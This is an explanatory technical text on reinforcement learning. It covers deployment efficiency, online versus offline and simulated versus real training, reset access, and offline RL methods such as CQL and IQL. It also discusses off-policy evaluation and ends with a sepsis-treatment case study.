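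Matsushima and colleagues proposed deployment efficiency as a measure of where a method lies between fully online and fully offline. A method is more deployment-efficient if it runs fewer different policies to collect data. If a learner runs $I$ policies in turn and each collects $B$ transitions, it has made $I$ deployments and collected $I \times B$ transitions. A million transitions can come from 5 deployments of 200,000 steps each or from a million deployments of one step each. Sample efficiency, the older measure, depends only on the total number of transitions.

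Deployments matter because a new policy often has to pass tests before anyone will run it. A hospital would want to review a new treatment policy, and a robotics team may have to work on the hardware. Matsushima and colleagues argue that safe-learning methods often give no guarantees in practice when they use neural networks, so engineers need to validate each policy before running it, and they can't do that a million times.

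The BREMEN algorithm is designed to limit how many times a new policy must be deployed to collect data. It starts by running a random policy. It uses the data to train several models of how the environment behaves, and trains a new policy to imitate the one that collected the latest batch. It then improves the new policy in small steps on experience simulated by the models, and runs the result to collect the next batch. The imitation and the small steps keep the policy close to behaviour that the data cover, since the models are unreliable elsewhere.

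On four simulated walking and running tasks, BREMEN learned successful policies in 5 to 10 deployments of 100,000 or 200,000 steps each. SAC and several other algorithms often made hardly any progress under the same limits. Without the limits, SAC needed much less data than BREMEN, but it ran a new policy at every step. ME-TRPO, an earlier algorithm that also learned a model of the environment, needed 100 to 300 deployments. Learning from a fixed dataset counts as one deployment.

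Huang and colleagues proved that better algorithms can't reduce the number of deployments to two or three for every task. They define deployment complexity as the number of deployments $K$ after which an algorithm returns a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best one, with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Each deployment may collect a large number of episodes $N$, but $N$ must be fixed in advance and can't grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Without the limit on growth, an algorithm could finish in a single deployment by trying a huge number of policies at once.

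Their proof covers tasks with $H$ steps in which $d$ numerical features of each state and action determine the rewards and the transition probabilities through linear formulas. In the worst case, the number of deployments must be at least of the order of

$$\frac{H}{\lceil \log_d (NH) \rceil}$$

With $d = 10$, $H = 50$ and a million episodes per deployment, this comes to about 6, ignoring a constant factor. If each deployment must use a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same situation, the bound rises to the order of $dH$, or 500 in this example.

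A learner can't study the later stages of a task until it can reach them. Huang and colleagues give the example of a medical treatment with several stages. If the first stage doesn't work, patients may drop out, leaving too little data to find a good second stage. The learner has to find a first stage that works and deploy the improved policy before it can learn about what follows. Each deployment extends its knowledge by a limited number of steps, so long tasks need many deployments.

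Deployment efficiency is a good measure of how much validation a project needs, but a poor measure of harm. If every step carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of a violation, a million steps will produce 100 violations on average, whether one policy took them all or a million policies took one each. Each deployment also counts the same, however risky its policy is. BREMEN's first deployment consists of 100,000 or more steps by a random policy, which would be reckless on most real machines. A single deployment can also contain many kinds of behaviour, because Huang and colleagues allow a policy that picks at random from a set of simpler policies at the start of each episode. They suggest extending their framework with an explicit safety constraint.

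Freezing the policy gives engineers a fixed version to test. But a frozen policy that makes a dangerous mistake will repeat it until the batch is complete, while a learner that updates constantly might stop making it after the first few accidents. Large batches are therefore safer only if the engineers check each new policy between batches and can stop a batch early when something goes wrong.

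## How the two distinctions combine

Whether the learner's actions reach a real system and whether it collects its own data are independent questions. Together they give four kinds of training, shown here with an example of each:

| | Online: the learner's own policies collect new data | Offline: the learner has a fixed record |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | A learner practises in an Atari emulator | A learner studies recorded games from the emulator |
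| Real | A learner moves the flaps on a model vehicle in a wind tunnel | A learner studies a hospital's treatment records |

### Who acts and what can go wrong

In online simulated training, the learner's mistakes damage nothing, and computing time limits how much data it can collect. Errors come from the simulator. If the simulated vat heats up too slowly, the learner will get the timing wrong, and further training in that simulator won't correct it. A simulator can also include real measurements. *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL* mentions a balloon project that uses real data to represent outside processes. This is still simulated training because the learner's choices don't move a real balloon.

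Real records contain actions already taken by others, such as a physician, a pilot or an existing controller. Learning from these records causes no further harm, but the learner can't find out what would have happened at a dose that no physician gave. Some errors come from such gaps, and others from anything that influenced the actions but wasn't recorded, such as how ill a patient looked.

With simulated records, an earlier policy acted in a simulator, so nobody was at risk. The learner has to cope with both the simulator's errors and the gaps in the record.

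Online training on the real system is the only combination in which a half-trained policy can break equipment or injure people. Real attempts also take time, equipment, energy and often human supervision, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, and a failure may leave a robot unable to continue its task. Training this way avoids simulator errors, but a test rig may differ from the target system, and the system itself may change as it wears.

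In the other three kinds of training, the policy does not act on the real equipment until training is finished. This protects the equipment during training, but it also means nobody has yet seen the policy work on it.

### Why anyone learns from simulated records

Researchers often train offline on simulated records, even though they could let the learner use the simulator directly. They do this mostly to test offline algorithms, because they can run the resulting policy thousands of times in the simulator to measure how good it is. For example, *Hybrid RL* (2022) includes experiments with records from a simulated task of 100 steps. One of the datasets came from a policy that followed the solution except for a random action about once in every 100 steps.

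Testing a policy learned from data recorded on real hardware also requires access to the hardware. *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware* (2023) therefore offers other researchers both datasets from a cluster of three-fingered robots, called TriFingers, and access to the cluster.

A team also needs simulated records to rehearse a project that will have only real ones. Jiang argues in *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL* that standard benchmarks have always been a kind of rehearsal, since nobody expects a policy trained on a simulated pendulum to control a physical one. He still recommends building a rough simulator for each new application, because his students often need weeks or months to get a standard algorithm working on a new problem, and because researchers may have tuned popular algorithms too closely to the usual benchmarks.

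A slow simulator is another reason to keep records. When a flow simulation takes three weeks, as Fan and colleagues' did, reusing its output is much faster than running it again.

### Kinds of access

Online learners differ a great deal in where they can start an attempt. A small task with 10 steps and four possible actions at each shows why this matters. One action advances to the next step, and the other three end the attempt. The learner can see which step it has reached but must learn which actions are right.

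Researchers call this kind of task a combination lock, and *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) traces it to work by Koenig and Simmons. The table ranks the kinds of access a learner might have, from strongest to weakest. It combines a ranking from Kakade's *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (2003) with a newer one from Li's *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

| Access | What the learner can do | Worst case in the 10-step task | Can a physical system offer it? |
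|---|---|---|---|
| Known model | Calculate the effect of any action | No trials, only calculation | No, engineers have approximate equations at best |
| Queries from any state | Try any action in any state, including states it has never reached | 40 single actions | Very rarely |
| Restarts from visited states | Return to any state it has seen before | 40 single actions | Only approximately |
| Restarts from a fixed start | Begin every attempt at step 1 | 31 attempts, or 175 actions | Yes, if someone or something resets it |
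| One unbroken stream | Continue from wherever it is | A single attempt, if failure is permanent | Yes |
| Fixed dataset | Study the record | Depends on the record | Yes |

The figure of 40 comes from three wrong actions and one right one at each of the 10 steps. A learner that always starts at step 1 needs at most 31 attempts, 30 failures and then a success, because a right action doesn't end the attempt and the learner can test an action at the next step straight away. But it has to repeat the steps it has already solved, so the worst case takes 175 actions in total. If it tries untested actions in random order, it fails 15 times on average.

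A learner with stronger online access can always imitate one with weaker access. For instance, as Li notes, a learner that can query any state can reproduce an ordinary attempt by making one query per step. A fixed dataset doesn't quite fit into this order, because an online learner can record its own attempts but may be unable to produce anything like an expert's records.

When the model is known, learning no longer depends on collecting data. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2024) describes finding the best policy in this case as a purely computational problem. Chess and Go have known models because people made up their rules. The Go program AlphaGo simulated possible continuations during its games, so it relied on simulator access even after training.

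Letting the learner query any state is hard even in a simulator. Yin, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2023) explain in *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* that the learner would have to know which states are possible, such as which combinations of position and velocity a robot arm can physically have. Restarting from visited states avoids this problem because those states must be possible.

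Yin and colleagues tested how much these restarts help. Their method starts some attempts at the normal starting point and the others from a state whose value is especially uncertain, chosen from a sample of visited states. On Deep Sea, a test task that is hard to explore, several standard learners easily succeeded with this method but never earned any reward without it. The method also enabled a fairly simple learner to beat human scores at *Montezuma's Revenge*.

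Restarts also help in tasks that involve chance. A simulator, unlike a real vat, can return to exactly the same state many times, so a learner can repeat an action from that state and average the results, as Mhammedi and colleagues' SimGolf algorithm does.

### How much better access helps

In the 10-step task, returning to visited states saves 135 actions at most. Li presents a general result that helps explain why the saving is so small. For some sets of candidate policies, even a learner that can query any state needs a number of samples at least of the order of

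$$\frac{\min\{A^H,\; |\Pi|,\; |\mathcal{X}|A\}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $A$ is the number of actions, $H$ the number of steps, $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies, $|\mathcal{X}|$ the number of states, and $\varepsilon$ how far the chosen policy's return may fall short of the best. The 10-step task has $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ possible action sequences and the same number of deterministic policies, but only $10 \times 4 = 40$ state-action pairs. The task is easy because the bound depends on the smallest of these three numbers. The $\varepsilon^2$ comes from averaging over chance outcomes, which this task doesn't have. Learners that can restart only from the beginning come close to the same bound.

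Better access matters far more when there are too many states to list. If each state is a camera image, the learner may never see the same one twice, so it can't keep track of which actions it has tried there. For such tasks, Li measures the difficulty of a set of policies by its spanning capacity. If the learner can return to visited states, the number of samples it needs in the worst case grows roughly in line with the spanning capacity. If it can start only at the beginning, then for some sets of policies the number of samples grows faster than any fixed power of the spanning capacity.

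The same difference affects how useful some records are. *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning from Offline Observation Alone* (Song, Bagnell and Singh, 2024) studies datasets that contain states but no actions. A learner with such a dataset can match the best policy that the data cover if it can restart from any state. The paper gives evidence that this is hard when every attempt must start at the beginning, unless the data meet further conditions.

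### What physical systems offer

A physical system naturally provides one unbroken stream of experience. Restarting it takes work, as the pauses between runs in Fan and colleagues' tank show. Experimenters can also start runs from varied positions, as Poudel and colleagues did with their steering motor. Kakade and Li both treat restarts from randomly selected states as a separate kind of access. This access is weaker than letting the learner choose its starting state, but it can expose the learner to states it would rarely reach on its own.

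*Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes learning without restarts as in some sense the default in reinforcement learning, although most researchers find it harder than learning with them. Common benchmarks hide this difficulty by resetting the environment automatically. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduces test tasks that don't provide these automatic resets.

*The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that SAC doesn't need restarts in principle, but that learners have failed at difficult tasks without them. The paper presents R3L, a system that learns on a real robot without human intervention. R3L works from camera images and measures its success by comparing these with example images of the goal.

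Without restarts, a learner placed in an unknown environment also "must cope with any youthful mistakes it makes", as Kakade puts it. If a wrong action in the 10-step task does permanent damage, the learner gets only one attempt, and a learner with no knowledge of the task has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of succeeding.

### The 10-step task in all four kinds of training

In a simulator, a learner that remembers which actions worked needs at most 31 attempts, and all its failures are simulated. A basic Q-learner can need far more if it gets a reward only for completing all 10 steps. Its estimates all start at zero and stay there until the first success, so until then it has no reason to prefer one action to another. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that with two actions per step and $H$ steps, such a learner needs at least $2^H$ attempts on average to see a reward. With four actions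 and 10 steps, the figure is $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes the performance of ε-greedy exploration on combination locks as potentially "disastrous rather than merely suboptimal".

Penalizing each failure would solve the problem in this case. A failed action's estimate would fall below zero, so a learner that always picks the action with the highest estimate would move on to an untested one and finish within 31 attempts.

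Even the inefficient learner is practical in simulation. Random attempts last only 1.33 actions on average, so at 1,000 actions a second, a million attempts take about 23 minutes. The simulator's accuracy is a bigger concern. If it treats the wrong action as correct at step 7, the trained policy will fail at that step every time on the real system.

Training online on the real system takes the same number of attempts, but up to 30 of the failures are physical. Such failures may be acceptable if a gripper drops a plastic cup, but not if a vat bursts. At one attempt a minute, the inefficient learner would need about two years, and almost every attempt would fail.

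With real records, the result depends on who chose the actions. One record from an expert shows the whole path, which the learner can copy. An operator who picks the right action 80% of the time at each step succeeds in about one attempt in nine. If the actions were chosen uniformly at random, only about one attempt in 1,048,576 succeeds, and every failure in the records really happened. The learner didn't cause those failures, but the project did if the team collected the records for it.

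Collecting records in simulation takes as many attempts but causes no physical failures. It also lets a team check in advance whether its plan will work. Suppose the team expects to receive 1,000 real records of random attempts. If it simulates 1,000 first, it will find that about four get past step 4 and only one gets past step 5. The learner would learn roughly the first half of the path and nothing about the rest. The team could then ask for an expert's records before anything breaks.

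Learners can also combine records with new attempts. *Hybrid RL* tests this in simulation on a much harder combination lock, with 100 steps and 10 actions at each. Random exploration has a $10^{-100}$ chance of earning the best reward. Hy-Q, the paper's algorithm, reliably solved the task with 500,000 recorded samples and at most 25 million new ones. BRIEE, the earlier algorithm used for comparison, needed five to ten times as many.

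### Classifying a system

Four questions are enough to classify most projects:

1. Do the learner's own policies collect new data during training? If not, the training is offline, and the next thing to find out is who or what produced the record and whether they acted on a real system.
2. If they do, can the learner's actions change the target system or anything else of value? If so, it is learning online on a real system. Otherwise, it is learning online in simulation.
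3. From which states can it start?
4. Do any of these answers change before release? If so, each stage needs its own classification.

The table applies these questions to eight published systems. One is a helicopter project by Bagnell and Schneider, which Kakade describes. A pilot flew the helicopter by remote control, and the researchers built a model from the flight data, then used the model to plan a policy.

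| System | What it trained on | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Go-Explore | An Atari emulator, with restarts from visited states | Online in simulation |
| Fan and colleagues' cylinder in the tank | A water tank, with restarts from a fixed start | Online on a real system |
| R3L | A real robot, in one unbroken stream | Online on a real system |
| Learners using the TriFinger datasets | Records from real robots | Offline from real records |
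| Bagnell and Schneider's helicopter | A pilot's flights, then a model built from them | Offline from real records, then simulation |
| Hy-Q | Simulated records and new simulated attempts | Offline and online, both simulated |
| Poudel and colleagues' steering motor | A simulator, then the real motor | Online in simulation, then on a real system |
| As and colleagues' robots | A simulator, then the real robots | Online in simulation, then on a real system |

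The helicopter is the hardest to classify. Planning in the model counts as simulated interaction, but like Ji and Filieri's small simulation, it adds no new information. The policy therefore depends throughout on what the pilot did. This also made an expert pilot valuable, because he could reach flight conditions the researchers couldn't otherwise have recorded.

The order of the stages also matters. *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning Breaks Sample Size Barriers in Linear MDPs* (2024) distinguishes "offline-to-online" methods, which start with records and then try to perform well while exploring, from "online-to-offline" methods, which explore states that the records cover poorly and then learn from the enlarged dataset. Online-to-offline methods need particular care on a real system, since previous operators may have avoided those states because they were dangerous.

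Two projects with the same classification can still carry different risks. Poudel and colleagues' real motor started with an untrained policy, while As and colleagues' robots started with policies trained in simulation. A useful description of a project therefore also includes what passes from one stage to the next, whether that is a policy, a dataset or only a list of settings.

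## Does learning from records make training safe?

The case for learning from real records is short: the learner never acts on the real system, so its training is harmless.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, accept this argument and write that "the policy training does not essentially pose any risk". *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two examples of the risks a team avoids this way. A robot can't safely crash thousands of times, and nobody will let a network controller overload a live network to find better routes.

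The argument is sound if the records already existed, but it covers only safety during training. The survey rates the safety of the finished policy separately. It counts all six of the offline algorithms it lists that learn under a safety constraint as safe during training, but for three of them it lists no guarantee that the policy is safe afterwards. Wachi and colleagues also call offline learning promising only "if enough data or high-fidelity simulation is available".

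To conclude that a policy is safe because its training was harmless, we must also assume that the records show what will happen when the policy acts. This assumption is hard to meet because a new policy is only worth having if it sometimes acts differently from the policy that produced the records.

### How the estimates go wrong

Q-learning can learn from records of anyone's actions, but its update also depends on actions that may not be in the records. The update moves the estimate for a recorded action towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$. The reward $r$ and the next state $s'$ come from the record, but the maximum is taken over every action available in $s'$, including those that nobody ever took there. A neural network can only estimate the values of these actions by extending patterns it found elsewhere. Han, Fang and colleagues (2026) call the resulting mistakes extrapolation error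 in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*.

Suppose a learner can choose among 10 actions in some state, each with a true value of 0. Its estimates of those values have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the 10 estimates still averages about 1.54, because taking the maximum selects the largest overestimate. With 100 actions, the highest estimate averages about 2.5.

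An online learner would soon correct this overestimate. It would try the action because its estimate is the highest, receive no reward, lower the estimate and move on to the next action. An offline learner can't try the action during training, so the estimate stays at 1.54 and the finished policy takes that action.

The error also spreads to actions that are in the record. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an action that leads to this state now appears to be worth $0.9 \times 1.54 = 1.39$, although it too is worth 0. If all 10 actions in the earlier state are inflated by this amount and also have fresh errors of their own, the highest estimate there averages 2.92. Repeating the calculation further back, the inflation of each action approaches

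$$\frac{0.9 \times 1.54}{1 - 0.9} \approx 14$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ it approaches about 150, in a task where no action has any value. The *Overview* in the documentation for SCOPE-RL, a software library, describes the same sequence: the policy picks unobserved actions with inflated values, the updates pass the inflation on, and the policy becomes unsafe and chooses harmful actions.

The errors can also be systematic. Suppose the operators of a vat always kept it between 30 and 40 degrees, and the yield rose steadily over this range. A network that extends the trend will give 60 degrees the highest value. If the bacteria die at 45, the record won't show it, even with another million hours of data from the same range.

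### How much the record has to cover

Coverage can be measured. Let $d_h^\pi(s,a)$ be the probability that a new policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$, and let $\mu_h(s,a)$ be the same probability for the behaviour policy. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between them:

$$C^\pi = \max_{h,s,a} \frac{d_h^\pi(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)}$$

If the two policies are identical, $C^\pi = 1$. If the new policy does anything that the behaviour policy never would, $C^\pi$ is infinite. For the policy that always picks the right action in the 10-step combination lock, $C^\pi$ is $1/0.8^{10}$, or about 9.3, when the records come from an operator who is right 80% of the time. It is $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576, when the records are of random actions.

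If the behaviour policy visits every state-action pair with a probability of at least $d_m$, then no policy has a coefficient above $1/d_m$. For this case, Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, cite an earlier result: finding a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best takes a number of recorded episodes of the order of

$$\frac{H^3}{d_m\,\varepsilon^2}$$

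With 10 steps, a reward of at most 1 per step and $\varepsilon = 1$, this comes to about 100,000 episodes if the rarest pair has a probability of 1 in 100, and 10 million if it is 1 in 10,000, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The measure is too strict in that a state no policy can reach makes $d_m$ zero and the bound infinite, though nobody needs to learn about such a state. Other results therefore require only that the record covers the best policy.

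Both kinds of result take the coverage as given. Xiao and colleagues ask how good it can be if a team has to choose the data-collecting policy in advance, without knowing the system, perhaps because a hospital must approve the policy first. Their answer is discouraging. For tasks with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps, there are cases in which any algorithm needs at least of the order of

$$\frac{A^{\min(S-1,\,H)}\,\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

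episodes to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy with probability $1 - \delta$. The hard cases are adapted from combination locks. With four actions, 10 steps and at least 11 states, the first factor is again 1,048,576. With 20 steps and at least 21 states, it is about a trillion. Choosing actions uniformly at random is the best a team can do in ignorance, and any other fixed policy makes the worst case worse.

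Xiao and colleagues prove that records from a good operator don't, in general, avoid this problem. Even if the behaviour policy is already close to the best, halving the remaining gap can take just as many episodes. Suppose a plant has a safe routine that earns 99% of the best possible return, and a combination lock that leads to the last 1%. The operator sensibly follows the routine, so the record contains enough information to copy him but almost none about how to improve on him.

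In the worst case, a learner that works only from records, without trying actions on the real system, needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This growth comes from the way the data are collected. If the team could sample any action in any state, the number of samples would grow only in proportion to $S \times A$, with additional factors for the horizon and the accuracy. But like the other forms of query access, this normally requires a simulator. Learners that choose their next action based on earlier results also avoid the exponential growth.

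It is a worst case, and Xiao and colleagues add that learning from records is tractable when the task has few steps or few states. For example, with two decisions and four options for each, the factor is only 16.

Another safety problem is that the records of a well-run plant contain hardly any accidents. Gao, Tu and colleagues (2025) note in *NeoRL-2* that operators of industrial equipment keep within its limits, so a learner sees only permitted behaviour and can't tell whether a new action would break a limit. Records from more careful operators therefore contain less information about where danger begins.

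### Staying close to the record

Most remedies bias the learner against actions that the record doesn't support. They differ in where they apply this bias and in what they guarantee.

#### Conservative value estimates

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), from 2020, lowers the estimates for unsupported actions. It adds a penalty to the usual error that Q-learning minimises:

$$\min_Q \; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{s}\!\left[\max_{\mu}\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu}\, Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_b}\, Q(s,a)\right] + \mathbb{E}\!\left[\big(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma\, \hat{Q}(s', \pi(s'))\big)^2\right]$$

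Here $\pi_b$ is the behaviour policy, $\hat{Q}$ is an earlier copy of the Q-function, and $\mu$ is the policy that chooses the actions with the highest current estimates. The first term lowers those estimates and raises the estimates for recorded actions. If the estimate for a recorded action falls too far, the second term raises it again, because the record contains the action's actual reward. Estimates for unrecorded actions get no such correction, so they end up low.

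Kumar, Zhou and colleagues introduced the method in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They proved that with a large enough $\alpha$ and under certain conditions, the estimated value of a policy at the recorded states does not exceed its true value. This is useful for limiting overestimation of the return, but it does not guarantee that the policy will avoid accidents. $\alpha$ is also hard to choose, since too small a value leaves the overestimates in place and too large a value suppresses good actions as well. SCOPE-RL describes CQL as known to be too conservative to generalise well.

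#### Learning without unseen actions

Implicit Q-learning (IQL), published in 2021, never asks for the value of an unrecorded action. It trains a separate estimate $V(s)$ of how good a state is, using only actions from the record, and then uses $r + \gamma V(s')$ as the target for Q. The loss for $V$ is lopsided:

$$L_\tau(u) = |\tau - \mathbb{1}(u < 0)|\, u^2, \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Suppose two actions, worth 0 and 10, appear equally often in the record for some state. With $\tau = 0.5$ the loss is symmetrical, and the $V$ that minimizes it is the average, 5. With $\tau = 0.9$, the loss weights falling short of the good action nine times as heavily as exceeding the bad one, and the minimizing $V$ is 9. As $\tau$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches 10, the value of the best recorded action. The policy then imitates recorded actions, giving more weight to those worth more than $V$.

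In the ideal case, IQL finds the best policy that can be assembled from recorded actions. That policy can beat every operator by combining the good start of one attempt with the good ending of another. But if nobody took the right action in some state, IQL won't find it. The values of recorded actions are also estimates, so an action that appears only once may look good by luck.

#### Constraints on the policy

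Other methods restrict the policy directly. TD3+BC, for instance, chooses the action that maximises

$$\lambda\, Q(s, \pi(s)) - (\pi(s) - a)^2$$

where $a$ is the recorded action. The weight $\lambda$ shrinks when the Q-values are large, so the policy copies the record more closely just when overestimation is likely.

Han and colleagues show that three families of constraints lie on one scale. In their framework, the best policy is proportional to

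$$\exp\!\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big)\; \pi_b(a \mid s)^{\lambda/\alpha}$$

Here $\alpha$ controls how random the policy is, and $\lambda$ sets how much the operators' habits count, which differs from its role in TD3+BC. Suppose that in some state operators chose action A, with value 0, 90% of the time and action B, with value 1, 10% of the time, and let $\alpha = 1$. At $\lambda = 0$, how often operators chose each recorded action has no effect, and the policy takes B 73% of the time. At $\lambda = 1$, it takes B 23% of the time, and at $\lambda = 2$ only 3%. When $\lambda$ is large, the policy in effect imitates the operators. Han and colleagues' algorithm, ACPO, adjusts $\lambda$ automatically during training.

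No setting is right for every record. In this example, the low setting is better if B is rare because operators overlooked it, but dangerous if they avoided it because it sometimes bursts a pipe and the few recorded uses happened to go well.

#### Safe policy improvement

The methods so far aim for a good policy. Safe policy improvement instead aims for a policy that is very unlikely to be worse than the one already in use. A common version requires

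$$\Pr\big[\, J(\pi) \ge J(\pi_b) - \zeta \,\big] \ge 1 - \delta$$

where $J$ is the expected return and $\zeta$ is the largest acceptable loss. If the return is a patient's chance of survival, the current policy achieves 80%, $\zeta$ is one percentage point and $\delta = 0.05$, the method has to deliver at least 79% with 95% confidence. The remaining 5% is the chance that the dataset was misleading enough to produce a worse policy, which would then affect every patient.

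One family of algorithms counts how often each action appears in each state in the data. These algorithms can improve on the behaviour policy only where the count is high. For actions with low counts, the new policy keeps the behaviour policy's probabilities, so with too little data the two policies are identical.

Simão (2023), in *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argues that decision-makers need this kind of assurance because they won't switch to a computed policy that might perform considerably worse. He also cuts the data the method needs by orders of magnitude by exploiting the structure of systems in which each variable depends on only a few others. When the behaviour policy is unknown, as with human decisions, an estimate of it from the records can still support a formal guarantee.

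This seems the most useful of the guarantees for a safety-critical system, because it compares the new policy with one people already accept. But if the accepted policy is dangerous, a new one that is no worse can be dangerous too. The guarantee also covers only the return, so if the reward leaves out rare accidents, the new policy can meet the criterion while causing more of them, unless the designer sets a similar requirement for the cost.

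### How these methods perform

CQL, IQL and TD3+BC date from 2020 and 2021, and researchers first tested such methods on favourable datasets. In *D4RL* (2020), a collection of simulated tasks that became a standard benchmark, most datasets contain a million samples or more. Xiao and colleagues complain that the promising results almost always come from data produced by a noisy version of a near-optimal policy. Cautious algorithms can do well on such data by staying close to it, but real plants rarely produce such data.

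Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) raise similar objections in *NeoRL*, drawing on their practical projects. They found that the usual datasets were too rich and exploratory, the baselines were too weak, and the step of validating a policy before use was missing. A fair test should compare the new policy with the operator's policy as it actually runs, without the noise added to make the data more varied.

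*NeoRL-2* has seven simulated tasks with features that Gao and colleagues encountered in industry, such as delays, outside disturbances and safety limits. For each task, a single policy collects the data, always making the same choice in the same situation. Most tasks have 100,000 training samples, but the one based on a fusion reactor has only 2,000.

Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for NeoRL‑2* gives scores for nine methods, including behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions. A score of 100 means a method performs as well as a good policy trained online.

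| Task | Policy that produced the data | CQL | TD3+BC | Best of nine methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water pipeline | 69.3 | 81.1 | 81.9 | 81.9 |
| Blood glucose control | 73.9 | 11.0 | 74.2 | 75.1 |
| Rocket landing | 75.3 | 74.3 | 79.7 | 79.7 |
| Hopping robot, varying friction | 28.7 | 33.0 | 29.5 | 35.1 |
| Two masses on springs | 56.6 | 70.2 | 60.0 | 78.7 |
| Fusion reactor | 48.8 | 55.9 | 54.6 | 59.6 |
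| Running robot with a safety limit | 73.6 | 71.2 | 68.6 | 71.2 |

TD3+BC beats the behaviour policy on six of the seven tasks, but it leads by five points or more on only two. CQL beats the behaviour policy on four. Gao and colleagues conclude that on most tasks, current methods don't significantly outperform the policy that produced the data.

The failures matter more for safety than the averages do. In blood glucose control, where the policy sets a simulated diabetic patient's medication, CQL learned from the records of a policy that scored 73.9 and produced one that scored 11.0. Behaviour cloning scored 75.1 on the same data. A conservative algorithm can therefore make a patient's treatment much worse than copying the records would.

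The last task has a small dataset and ends an attempt with a large negative score as soon as the robot breaks its safety limit. None of the nine methods matched the behaviour policy. RAMBO, which trains in a simulator it builds from the records, averaged −422. This score suggests that its policies often broke the limit. The tests were run in simulation, but on a real machine the policies would have caused damage on their first day of use, even though training them was harmless.

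Newer algorithms do better. On the running and hopping tasks of the original NeoRL benchmark, *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) reports an average of 56.1 for CQL and 73.3 for the best method in its comparison. The paper's own algorithm, NEUBAY, averages 64.7 without an explicit penalty for unfamiliar actions, so an algorithm can cope with a fixed record without CQL's kind of pessimism. In 2026, Han and colleagues reported state-of-the-art overall performance for ACPO on D4RL and NeoRL-2.

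These results show that no algorithm is reliably safe to use straight after offline training, so someone has to identify the bad policies first. They don't establish how the methods would perform in a real plant, since Gao and colleagues built their simulators to reproduce particular difficulties and don't claim the simulators are accurate.

### Judging a policy without running it

On a benchmark, researchers find bad policies by running them in the simulator. A hospital can't do this, so it would like to use off-policy evaluation, which uses the same kind of records that trained a policy to estimate how well it would do.

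The classic method is importance sampling. It reweights each recorded attempt by how much more likely the new policy $\pi$ would have been to produce the same actions:

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{H} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The estimate is the average of $w$ times the return. It is correct on average if the behaviour policy's probabilities are known and are never zero for an action the new policy might take. This method needs no model of the system but can require an enormous number of records.

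Suppose the behaviour policy picks one of two actions at random at each of 20 steps, and the new policy chooses without randomness. A record is useful only if all 20 actions match the new policy's choices, which happens with probability $1/2^{20}$, or about one in a million. A matching record gets a weight of 1,048,576 and all others get zero. A team with 100,000 records has a 91% chance of having no match.

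A popular variant, weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. This prevents absurdly large estimates but doesn't make up for missing evidence. If only one patient's record matches the policy being evaluated and that patient survived, the estimated survival rate is 100%.

Evaluation is much easier when the new policy resembles the behaviour policy. If the behaviour policy has a 90% chance of choosing the same action as the new policy at each step, about 12% of 20-step records match in full. The method therefore works best for small changes, as does safe policy improvement. A behaviour policy that never varies, like those in NeoRL-2, provides no matching records for any policy that departs from it.

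Other methods estimate the new policy's value with a learned Q-function or model. They can use records that only partly match the new policy, but they have to guess what happens after an unrecorded action, so they can make the same kind of error they are supposed to detect. Xiao and colleagues note that these methods can avoid the exponential growth if the behaviour policy covers the states and actions well enough. Finding a good policy and recognising it as good therefore both depend on coverage.

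*NeoRL* (2021) compared ways of choosing among trained policies and found that the offline evaluation methods of the time did little better than picking one at random. It recommends at least keeping a separate set of records for evaluation, because a policy may look good on its training data by exploiting chance patterns in that data.

### Sepsis treatment

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Physicians use fluids and vasopressors (drugs that narrow the blood vessels) to maintain blood pressure, but they disagree about doses and timing. It would be unacceptable to let a half-trained policy experiment randomly on patients, but hospitals already have detailed records of thousands of cases. Sepsis treatment should therefore be one of the most favorable cases for offline learning.

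#### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues made the best-known attempt in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2018). They developed the policy on 17,083 intensive-care admissions in one American database and tested it on 79,073 admissions in another. They sorted patients' conditions into 750 states and treatments into 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, with a new decision every four hours. The reward depended on whether the patient survived.

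Using weighted importance sampling, they estimated that the policy had a higher value than the physicians' treatment. They also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the policy's recommendations.

The importance-sampling estimate has the problem just described. If physicians chose the recommended combination half the time, only one patient in 1,024 would match the policy over ten decisions, or about 77 in a cohort of 79,073. The real weights are less extreme, but a large cohort can still contain little evidence about a policy that departs from common practice.

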